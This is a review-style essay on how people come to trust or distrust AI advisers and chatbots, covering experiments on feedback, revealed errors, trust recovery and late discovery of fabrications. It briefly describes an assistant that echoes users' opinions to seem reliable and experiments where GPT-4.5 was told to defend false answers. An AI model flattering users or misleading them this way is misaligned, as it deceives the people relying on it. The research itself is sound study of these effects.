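weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 60% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went beyond the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. Ahn and colleagues call this behavioural trust, but it is closer to what language model researchers call reliance.

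Feedback raised the average weight people gave the AI's estimate by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Charts that explained the system's predictions had no robust effect. Feedback improved accuracy by less, and the improvement was statistically significant in only one experiment. One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. They went beyond the AI's estimate in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without it, and moved away from it in 7% of cases with feedback and 3% without it.

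After following advice that made an estimate worse, people with feedback gave the next piece of advice less weight. People without feedback didn't, since they couldn't know that the advice had hurt them. Giving it less weight isn't always sensible, because a single bad outcome is weak evidence against a forecast. A couple may decide against a second date even though the system correctly put the chance of one at 70%. Feedback on a factual answer is usually clearer, because there is a definite answer to whether, for example, a court case exists.

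### How people judge advisers without feedback

In studies of human advisers, people have sometimes told good advice from bad without learning the right answers. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. In one task, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people guessed the years of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range around it. A range from 1100 to 2020 would reveal that the adviser had no idea. For the US Constitution, an estimate of 1450 would be absurd, while a close guess such as 1778 might remind people of what they half knew. The students who talked to GPT-4.5 had fewer such clues, since they saw only two options and the assistant could argue fluently for either.

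Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that your own confidence is a more general clue to an adviser's reliability. If you are certain of your answer and an adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong, so you can trust them less from then on. If you are unsure, a disagreement should count for less. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes contained more dots and heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers. Half also heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Both groups favoured the more accurate advisers and those whose stated confidence matched their accuracy.

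The method works only if people are fairly accurate themselves. Suppose that a user is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b on two-option questions, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time |
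| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 71% (about the level in the dots task) | 54% | 67% |
| 95% | 59% | 86% |

A user who is right half the time agrees equally often with good and bad advisers, so agreement can't help the user tell them apart. The students in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues were in this position, because they had answered only 49% of the 30 questions correctly. The researchers also chose the first four discussion questions so that each student had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right and always-wrong assistants therefore looked alike to a student without feedback, since each agreed with two of the student's confident answers and disagreed with the other two.

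The researchers acknowledge that this may have blocked learning from agreement. Their experiments show that people without feedback fail to judge an assistant's reliability when agreement carries no information. People might do better on subjects they know well.

Agreement can also mislead users. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) report nine experiments in which people got to know two computerised advisers and then chose between them. Without feedback, people could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they tended to choose advisers who agreed with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other more agreeable, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of people without feedback varied widely. Ahn and colleagues cite a similar result by Lu and Yin, who found that people with little information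 about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them.

This habit is risky if an assistant tends to adopt the user's opinion. In an invented example, a user is right 70% of the time and an assistant 80% of the time, and they agree on 62% of questions. If the assistant instead repeated the user's opinion on a random half of the questions, agreement would rise to 81%, so the user would think the assistant had improved even though its accuracy had fallen to 75%.

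Findings about human advisers may not carry over to chatbots in other ways. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, a better record helped GPT-5 but made no significant difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% of people after four right answers and 45% after two. On the last question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a false answer, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between true and false answers was larger for humans, but not significantly so.

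### Why did students resist false claims but not distrust the assistant?

Students without feedback resisted many false claims. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, the always-right assistant persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. But the two were equally persuasive on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues found this puzzling, and suggest that students felt confident enough to keep their own answers but needed outside confirmation before concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

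A simpler explanation may be that students without feedback noticed very few errors. The always-wrong assistant agreed with two of each student's wrong answers, and the student would have counted those as correct. On the other two questions, it persuaded the student about half the time. If students counted as errors only the claims they rejected, they would have counted an average of 0.94 errors (2 × 0.47) in four questions, compared with 0.34 (2 × 0.17) for the always-right assistant. The always-wrong assistant would then have seemed wrong about 24% of the time, and the always-right one about 9%.

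Without feedback, the two groups therefore differed by only 0.6 visible errors. In the first experiment, where feedback revealed every error, the groups differed by four, which reduced the assistant's success on the fifth question by 34 percentage points. If the effect were proportional, 0.6 errors would reduce it by about 5 points, too little for a study of this size to detect. Students may have become slightly more sceptical, as their evidence would justify.

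The ratings are compatible with this. Students without feedback rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 3.0 to the assistant that was always right, and 4.0 to both the one that was wrong half the time and the one that was wrong every time. They noticed some unreliability but could not tell the last two apart. Jones and colleagues point out that students may also have based these ratings on how often they had gone along with the assistant. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people who reported an error in a model's reasoning gave it low trust ratings even though nobody had confirmed the error, which is some evidence that outside confirmation isn't always necessary.

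A general tendency to follow advice could also help explain why students accepted so many answers from an assistant with a bad record. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* describes research in which people seemed to find following advice rewarding in itself, and a model of learning in which they prefer advice to their own experience even when the advice is wrong. This tendency doesn't explain why conversations persuaded 42% of students in the third experiment and one-line hints only 17%, since both gave the same advice.

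Researchers could separate these explanations by varying how many of a person's confident, correct beliefs the assistant contradicts. If people who saw it contradict four such beliefs became sceptical without feedback, the students' problem was probably that they saw too few errors they could recognise. If people kept accepting its answers, outside confirmation of the errors would seem more important.

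Knowledge helped people resist individual falsehoods. Jones and colleagues pooled each person's first question with the last questions from three experiments, because the truth of the assistant's claims on these questions was unrelated to the record the person had seen. True claims were only about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones for people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points more persuasive for people who were 90% confident. In the third experiment, true claims were no more persuasive than false ones when given as bare hints, so something in the conversation must have helped people tell them apart. A liking for effortful thinking predicted which students would resist falsehoods, but self-rated expertise in the subject did not.

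### From deliberate falsehoods to hallucinations

GPT-4.5 had instructions to defend its false answers, and it backed down in only a small minority of the conversations where it argued for a position. A model that hallucinates has no such instructions, and it may correct itself when a user objects or give a different answer when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Users who question its answers may therefore get clues that these students did not. But many hallucinations concern obscure facts, and a user can't easily dispute a claim about a court case they have never heard of.

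With feedback, the students rated the always-wrong assistant about as likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to mislead them (5.9). If they couldn't tell deliberate errors from unintentional ones, they would probably have reacted to unintentional errors in much the same way.

The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from experiments that used students at one American university and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The students earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations in a single session. The fourth experiment used a newer model and adults with an average age of 37, but everyone received feedback, so it supports only the finding that people learn with feedback.

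Real assistants also make errors less often than one that is always wrong, so users would need far more feedback to judge them. Four checked answers were enough to identify that one, but would rarely be enough to tell a good assistant from a mediocre one. Even a user who checks 20 answers has a 67% chance of finding no error if 2% of answers are false, and a 19% chance if 8% are false.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* presents a more optimistic model, in which repeated use gradually matches people's trust to what an assistant can do. The model is based on users' responses to a single survey, which did not track their trust over time. It also requires users to find out whether the answers turned out to be right. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback were no less willing to accept the assistant's claims after several conversations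 than at the start.

How much feedback users get depends on what they ask for. A programmer soon finds out if code doesn't run, but a rejected job application is poor evidence that the assistant's advice was bad, and a question about a friend's motives may never be settled. The trust people gain from answers they can check may affect how they treat answers they can't. No experiment here tested whether trust carries over from one topic to another. But some of the students let the assistant talk them out of a correct answer after seeing it be right four times, which is a reason to expect that someone whose code has worked all week will more readily accept an invented citation.

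## How far does trust fall after a revealed error, and does it recover?

A betting game with a simulated assistant provides the most detailed record of how much trust users lose when they learn that an answer was false, and how many good answers it takes to win it back. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) found that five confidently wrong answers lowered people's bets for the rest of the session.

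### Sixty bets on an assistant's answers

Participants saw 60 questions one at a time, each with the assistant's answer and its stated confidence. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment, then learned the truth and won or lost the money. People in an earlier version had looked up the answers to real questions, so the researchers invented questions with fictional premises, which left the stated confidence as the only useful clue.

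The assistant was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A person who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly.

A control group of 39 people saw only normal answers. Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 normal ones. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Dhuliawala and colleagues also estimated a drop of 1.4 cents using an interrupted time series, which compares each person's bets after the errors with what their earlier bets would predict.

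Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors, again starting at the eleventh question.

| Confident errors | Estimated drop in bets | Average bet soon after the errors | Average bet, questions 41–60 | Correct verdicts soon after | Correct verdicts, questions 41–60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
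| 3 | 0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The researchers describe the recovery as very slow, but it is hard to see any recovery in these averages. People who had seen five errors bet 1.2 cents less than the control group at first and 1.5 cents less in the last 20 questions.

The effect of a single error could have been chance (p = 0.24). But that group had only 27 people, and they bet 0.4 cents less than the control group in both periods, so a small lasting effect is possible. Of the results in the table, this one matters most for ordinary chatbot users, who probably discover most fabrications one at a time, but it is also the least certain.

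Beyond five errors, the bets stopped falling. One reason may be that people were betting on their own judgment of each answer, so someone who was sure the assistant was wrong could bet 10 cents on "wrong". A low bet therefore shows doubt that the stated confidence is informative, which isn't quite the same as distrust of the answers. People who saw nine errors bet slightly more than those who saw five, but were right much less often. Some of them may have decided that high confidence meant a wrong answer, and bet against answers that were right.

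By the end, the group with five errors gave correct verdicts 90% of the time, about as often as the best simple rule allows, but still bet 1.5 cents less per question than the control group. At that accuracy, each cent bet earned 0.8 cents on average (0.9 − 0.1), so they earned about 1.2 cents less per question than they would have by betting as much as the control group.

Some of this caution was justified. Over the whole session, about 85% of the answers this group saw with a stated confidence between 70% and 85% were right, compared with all of them in the control group. No misleading answer had a stated confidence below 70%, so participants had no similar reason to bet less on answers below that level.

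### Needless doubt and other topics

Another 40 people saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence instead of the confident errors. They also bet less than the control group afterwards, but the drop was smaller than after the confident errors.

After the misleading answers, people earned 4.2 cents per question when the assistant had been needlessly doubtful and 4.0 cents when it had been confidently wrong, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. Needless doubt seems to have hurt people's decisions nearly as much as false confidence, even though it lowered their bets less.

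Distrust also spread between topics. Two further groups, with 62 people in total, answered a mixture of trivia and mathematics questions, and the confident errors affected only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over, although people could see which type of question they were answering. A lawyer who discovers an invented case might likewise become warier of the same chatbot's travel advice. But the experiment took less than seven minutes on average, which is too short to measure how long such wariness would last.

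### Failures and successes in automation research

Research on automation has repeatedly found that trust falls more after a failure than it rises after a success. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured both changes in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Their 75 participants memorised pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they tried to pick the picture they had seen from a pair. In each trial, they chose on their own, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. Each time, after learning whether their final choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

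| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own choices were the same, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by about three times as much as a right one raised it (3.7 against 1.2, and 4.2 against 1.6). Yang and colleagues treat the larger effect of failures as a general property of trust, sometimes called negativity bias. The word "bias" may be too strong. Suppose that people simply move their trust a fixed fraction k of the way towards what they have just seen:

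new trust = old trust + k × (result − old trust)

If trust moves a fraction k of the way toward each result, scored as 100 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one, then trust of 75 rises by 25k after a right recommendation and falls by 75k after a wrong one. The fall is three times as large even though the rule gives failures no extra weight. Errors by a mostly reliable aid are more surprising than its successes, so they should change people's minds more. The rule also predicts that trust in a more reliable aid should rise less after each success. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the changes in trust, but they had only about 25 people at each reliability level, and trust ratings may not behave like estimated percentages.

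*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides better evidence that the asymmetry isn't fixed. The researchers had 200 people judge whether a simulated AI was right about which colour of dots was more numerous. There were equal numbers of each colour, so people could only go by the AI's stated confidence and the feedback after each of 50 trials. The researchers then fitted a learning model similar to the rule above, but with separate fractions for right and wrong answers.

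When the AI was overconfident, people's baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). When it was underconfident, trust changed more slowly after wrong answers (0.14) than after right ones (0.51). People seem to have learned most from the results that showed how the AI's confidence was misleading. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and only 19% in the last ten. Users who get prompt feedback can learn to discount constant overconfidence, so a consistently overconfident assistant may be easier to adjust to than one whose confidence is usually accurate but occasionally misleading.

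The figures in the picture experiment also imply fairly quick recovery, since about three right recommendations would make up for one wrong one. In the betting game, 45 normal answers weren't enough to make up for the confident errors. The results may differ because the picture aid's errors were scattered and participants knew to expect some, while the confident errors came in a burst and undermined a signal that people had learned to use. The researchers also measured trust differently, so this is only a possible explanation.

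### The first failure

Users may lose an especially large amount of trust in automation the first time it fails after working perfectly. Human-factors researchers call this the first-failure effect. Yang and colleagues describe two older examples. In an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose gently while a pump worked, then dropped sharply when the pump developed a fault on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found a similarly sharp decline after one or two failures among 20 successes.

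Trust fell sharply a second time in the pasteurisation plant, so the name may be misleading. If the first failure were especially damaging because it destroyed a belief that the system was perfect, the second should have lowered trust much less. The learning rule is a simpler explanation: any failure after a long run of successes lowers trust sharply, whether or not it is the first.

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked people's trust in automated driving from one intersection to the next. Trust typically fell drastically once people saw that the automation was imperfect, then gradually rose again as long as it made no further errors.

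In the betting game, about three of the first ten answers were already wrong, so the eleventh was the first confident error but not a first failure in this sense. Many chatbot users are in a similar position because they have already heard of hallucinations or seen one. A first-failure effect seems more likely among new users, or among people whose chatbot has always been right about one subject.

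### Experiments with language models and other generative tools

In recent experiments, people used a tool less after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

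Those differences are small. The tool succeeded 90% of the time in the first group's demonstration and 50% of the time in the last group's, so the chance to use it was worth about 44% less to the last group, but that group's bids were only 22% lower. People may have doubted their own ability to write a prompt, which would lower all the bids but wouldn't explain why they fell so little in proportion. The bids suggest that people who had seen one error were already cautious and that four more errors made them only modestly more cautious.

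The experiment also offers evidence on why easy errors did more damage in the study by Madhavan and colleagues. People may have noticed those errors more, or taken them as stronger evidence of incompetence. In this experiment, people saw every error and a summary of the results, so difficulty could hardly have affected what they noticed. They bid only slightly less after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones (23 against 25 cents, p = 0.16), which favours the explanation based on noticing. However, their ratings of how useful AI would be to them fell more after easy errors, so the explanation based on incompetence may still be partly right.

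The closest evidence for conversations with a real language model comes from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students learned the correct answer after each discussion with GPT-4.5. An exploratory analysis tracked how often the assistant changed students' minds when it disagreed with them.

| Assistant's record | First question | Fourth question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
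| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Three revealed errors lowered the always-wrong assistant's success by 21 percentage points, while three right answers raised the always-right assistant's success by 15 points. This asymmetry is much weaker than in the picture experiment, though a success rate that starts at 80% has little room to rise. The half-right assistant's success fell as much as the always-wrong one's, despite fewer errors. Each percentage comes from only about 20 students, so neither comparison is reliable. The assistants never changed their behaviour, so an unreliable one could not regain trust with a run of good answers.

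So neither experiment measures recovery. Many respondents to the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reported losing trust, but only two said they used language models less as a result. That could mean trust recovers quickly, or that people keep using a tool they trust less.

Two small studies did measure recovery, but with robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people rated their trust in a robot that delivered building materials. Trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 out of 100 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. It returned to 65.6 after the robot apologised with a sad face, then settled at 61.0. The fall was again larger than the rise, though less than twice as large. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), with 38 people, trust recovered partly after a single breach, and almost fully if the robot had explained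 itself.

Verbal attempts to repair trust may work less well when errors continue. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct themselves, cites research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated breaches. In that research, evidence that the system had improved raised trust above its original level.

### Does a fabrication cost more than an equally harmful error?

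Some results, such as the reactions to chatbots' apologies in *Who's Sorry Now*, suggest that people judge fabrications more harshly than ordinary factual errors. But fabrications may also do more harm than those errors, and harm itself affects trust. In the picture experiment, people whose first choice had been right lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to the aid's wrong recommendation and 3.7 points if they ignored it, although the aid had made the same error in both cases.

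The betting game has the same problem. An ordinary error came with low confidence, so people usually bet on "wrong" and won money. A confident error cost them money, and that loss alone could have made them more cautious, whatever they thought of the false confidence. It is fairer to compare confident errors with correct answers given with low confidence, because both led people into losing bets. The confident errors lowered later bets more, but this comparison still can't separate the effect of false confidence from the effect of a wrong answer.

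A better design would keep the false answer and its consequences the same and vary only where the answer came from. For example, in the car comparison task used by Spatharioti and colleagues, the tool could give everyone the same wrong cargo space for the Toyota 4Runner, so that everyone who believed it chose the same wrong car and lost the same bonus. Researchers would then tell a random half that the figure was a real measurement taken with the seats up, and the other half that the model had made it up. Users would need this explanation because the two errors would otherwise look identical. Hedging the figure for a random half of each group would separate the effect of confidence from the effect of fabrication.

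Participants would also have to keep using the tool after the error, rating their trust and making further choices over the next 20 or more correct answers. With a control group that saw no error, the experiment would show whether trust in a fabricating model recovers more slowly as well as whether it falls further.

Such a study would need far more people than the betting game, which had about 30 per group. In the picture experiment, individual changes in trust after a wrong recommendation had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 points, the effect of the outcome in that experiment, researchers would need about 180 people in each group. They would probably need more, because those changes were averaged over several errors per person and a single error gives a noisier measurement.

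## What changes when an error is discovered late?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user on Monday that the last bus home on Sunday leaves at 23:40, when it actually leaves at 22:40. If she checks the timetable on Tuesday, she discovers the error before it does any harm. If she doesn't, she discovers it on Sunday night, after she has missed the bus. If a friend drives her home instead, she may never discover it, and will keep asking the same chatbot about buses.

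An assistant can make an error at one time, the error can do harm at another, and the user can discover it at a third. Most experiments on trust don't separate these times. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people saw a wrong answer, judged it, learned the truth and won or lost their bet before the next question. In ordinary use, fabrications can go undiscovered for much longer. Several experiments have varied when an error occurs, but hardly any have varied when people find out about it.

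### Errors early and late in a relationship

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people assess 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving algorithmic advice. An error in the advice lowered people's reported trust whether it came early or late, and trust recovered quickly. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after an early error, and then also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

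*Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) found something similar in two experiments on trust between people, with 138 and 108 students. Each student played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner who was really a computer program. In every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both did better if they both cooperated than if they both defected, but either could gain by defecting while the other cooperated.

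The partner defected twice in a row, either at the start, after 5 rounds or after 10 rounds, and then cooperated for 30 rounds. In a control group, the partner never defected. The students were told when only ten rounds remained, and the researchers treated cooperation in those rounds as a sign of trust, because the partner had less and less to lose by defecting.

| Partner defected in | Cooperation in last 10 rounds, first experiment | Cooperation in last 10 rounds, second experiment | Partner's trustworthiness (1–7), first experiment |
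| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No round | 88% | 83% | 6.28 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% | 4.57 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% | 5.19 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% | 5.07 |

A betrayal at the start still reduced cooperation after 20 friendly rounds, while a betrayal after ten good rounds did not. But students rated the late betrayer more than a point less trustworthy than a partner who had never betrayed them. In the experiment by Kahr and colleagues, a late error also reduced trust but not reliance. Continued use after a late error is therefore poor evidence that users still trust the system.

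When Lount and colleagues combined their experiments, they also found that participants who had been betrayed at any point cooperated less in the last round. They take this to mean that trust never fully recovered. The evidence is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.04 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Bottom and colleagues (2002), described by Lount and colleagues, defections after 15 cooperative rounds provoked more emotional messages and reduced cooperation more than defections after 5 rounds. That experiment did not include a betrayal at the very start.

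Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, also found that late errors could reduce trust more. Their 364 participants played the part of military operators or social media moderators and watched an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups, the system wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came at the end, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came at the end. When the researchers excluded the groups that saw no error, the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors was weaker (p = 0.08).

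Shorter accounts of other studies also disagree. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a project summary about error timing despite its title, reports that early errors reduce trust more than later ones. The Berlin University Alliance describes a student experiment in which trust was higher after an early error than after a late one, but the weight people gave the advice did not differ significantly.

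Part of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring trust at different times. In the learning rule from the previous section, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If trust starts at 80 out of 100 and the fraction is 0.1, the rule gives these values.

| Order of answers | Trust at the end |
| --- | --- |
| 1 wrong, then 13 right | 92.9 |
| 13 right, then 1 wrong | 85.4 |
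| 13 right, 1 wrong, then 13 right | 96.3 |

A late error appears to damage trust more than an early one when trust is measured at the end of a 14-answer session, because no right answers have followed to restore it. If 13 right answers also follow the late error, the early error appears slightly more damaging. Freel and colleagues made the first kind of comparison, and Lount and colleagues made the second by always adding 30 cooperative rounds.

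An immediate betrayal still reduced cooperation by about 20 percentage points after 20 good rounds, although the rule predicts that little difference would remain by then. First impressions probably matter in their own right, at least between people. In the second experiment, students' opinions of their partner straight after the betrayal statistically accounted for the later difference in cooperation.

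### How little is known about late discovery

Participants in these experiments generally discovered an error as it happened. Lount's students learned of a defection as soon as the round ended, and Freel's participants could see that the flagged image was harmless. A late error in these studies was therefore also a recent one. When a user discovers a fabrication late, it may date from much earlier, possibly the first day of use, so neither "early" nor "late", as these studies use the terms, describes it.

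Experiments on delayed discovery are hard to find. The closest one is *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). Participants played six games, with recommendations from several AI advisers at each decision point. After each game, they rated their trust in each adviser and named situations where they thought it had given bad advice. The researchers examined how the outcome of one game affected participants' strategy in the next.

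This design reproduces one feature of real delays. Players can see from a poor final score that something went wrong, but not which recommendation was responsible, so they may blame the wrong adviser. However, the delay lasts no longer than a game, and players may never learn for certain which advice was bad.

Researchers could test the effect of late discovery directly by giving everyone the same false answer at the same point and varying only when they learn the truth. For example, the tenth of 60 answers could be false, and randomly assigned groups could be told immediately, 20 answers later, or a week later. The false answer would have to cause every group the same harm at the same time, or the researchers couldn't separate the effect of when people discovered the error from the effect of the harm. They would also need to measure trust throughout, because by the time of a single rating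 at the end, the groups' trust would have had different amounts of time to recover.

Without such a test, the effect of delay has to be pieced together from its likely consequences:

- the user comes to rely more on the assistant before the discovery
- earlier answers that nobody checked come into doubt
- the error does more harm
- other people, or the user, blame the user for not checking

### What happens to the answers nobody checked?

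The second consequence is the easiest to calculate, using a beta distribution, a standard way to describe a belief about an unknown rate. Beta(a, b) describes a belief about as firm as that of a user who has seen *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and its mean is a/(a + b). Suppose a user's belief in an assistant's accuracy is Beta(19, 1), with a mean of 95%. She then accepts 140 answers without checking them, and one later proves false.

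If she counts the other 139 answers as right, her belief becomes Beta(158, 2), with a mean of 98.8%, so she thinks the assistant is more reliable than she did at the start, despite discovering a fabrication. If she counts only the known failure, her belief becomes Beta(19, 2), with a mean of 90.5%. She knows of one error in both cases, and the difference comes only from how she treats the answers whose accuracy she doesn't know.

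Whether trust falls also depends on what the user believed just before discovering the error. A user who had counted all 140 answers as right would have reached Beta(159, 1), which has a mean of 99.4%. The table compares four ways of treating unchecked answers.

| Treatment of unchecked answers | Before discovery | After discovery | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts them as right unless proved wrong | 99.4% | 98.8% | −0.6 |
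| Ignores them throughout | 95.0% | 90.5% | −4.5 |
| Counts them as right until the discovery, then ignores them | 99.4% | 90.5% | −8.9 |
| Treats them as weak evidence | 98.1% | 96.3% | −1.8 |

The last row is for a user who would notice a quarter of false answers unaided. An answer that raises no suspicion is then slight evidence in the assistant's favour, because she might have noticed if it were false.

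If users treat unchecked answers the same way throughout, the timing of the discovery doesn't affect their final estimate, because the same evidence in a different order leads to the same belief. Delay matters in the third row, where the discovery changes how the user interprets past answers. The longer she has been accepting answers, the more evidence she discards and the further her trust falls.

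That reaction can be reasonable. A user who catches an error learns that the assistant is fallible but that her own checking works. If she discovers the error later, she learns that her checking failed too. Suppose she had thought it equally likely that she catches 90% of false answers or only 10%. After missing one, she should think it 90% likely that she catches only 10%. It should then reassure her much less that the other 139 answers seemed fine.

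The reliability estimate also depends on how the error was found. If a colleague carefully checked all 140 answers and found only one false, 98.8% is a fair estimate. If the colleague checked a single answer at random and it was false, 90.5% is closer. A user who hears only that "one of the answers was wrong" can't tell which estimate applies.

Real users don't calculate like this. In the first row, a new error barely lowers trust because the record is long, but in the picture experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation typically lowered trust by about 4 points out of 100. The model also assumes that each answer is equally likely to be false. A lawyer who discovers an invented case might reasonably doubt every citation and still trust the chatbot's grammar.

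Little is known about which row describes most people. One respondent in the survey on calibrated trust came to doubt every answer AI had ever given, as in the third row. In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust rose while the aid caused no trouble, which suggests that people count uneventful use in an aid's favor. But the students in that experiment could check each diagnosis and see whether the repair worked, so the aid's good record was partly verified.

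### More reliance and more harm

Until users discover an error, they have no new reason to be careful. They may start asking harder questions, check less, or build further work on the false answer. Suppose an analyst takes a wrong exchange rate from a chatbot in January and uses it in every monthly report. If she discovers this one error in December, she will have twelve reports to correct.

It is unclear whether this extra reliance makes the eventual loss of trust larger or smaller. Kahr's and Lount's results suggest that a good record reduces the loss. But in those experiments the record remained good after the error came to light, because the earlier advice had been sound and the partner really had cooperated. A user who discovers an old fabrication learns that the assistant's apparently good record contained at least one failure, so the record may do less to limit her loss of trust.

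The evidence that harm matters is better. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 3.03 in the severe-error conditions and 3.27 in the mild-error conditions. These averages seem to include groups that saw no error, which would make the difference look smaller. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". However, nobody in the experiment was harmed, so participants were reacting to what might have happened.

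The speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues involved a small but actual setback. When people gave the AI's advice less weight after it had misled them, their next estimate tended to be less accurate. The researchers point out that this can keep people from getting the full benefit of a system that is better than they are on average. The analysis was exploratory, and people learned the outcome immediately.

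Delay can also protect the chatbot's reputation by hiding where the harm came from. If the analyst's company loses money in December, she may suspect the market, her own arithmetic or a colleague long before she thinks of an answer the chatbot gave her in January. Even large harm should lower trust in the chatbot only if the user traces it back to the answer.

### Does it matter who reveals the error?

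A user may discover an old error by chance, or learn of it from someone else or from the assistant. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared sources of correction. The researchers recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot built partly on GPT-4o. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, the correction came from Drew, a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a webpage.

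| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. The differences in trust were moderate (d of about 0.6) and statistically significant, although the degrees of freedom show that the tests covered only 102 of the 120 people. Participants who had confided more in Drew changed their minds more when Drew did the correcting (r = 0.38), but not when the correction came from elsewhere.

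The researchers conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. The study can't establish this, because it had no group without an error and no trust rating from before the correction. Self-correction may have prevented a loss of trust or only made the loss smaller. The self-correction group also had an extra conversation with Drew, in which it asked about their reasoning and presented accurate evidence, while the last thing the other groups learned about Drew was that it had been wrong.

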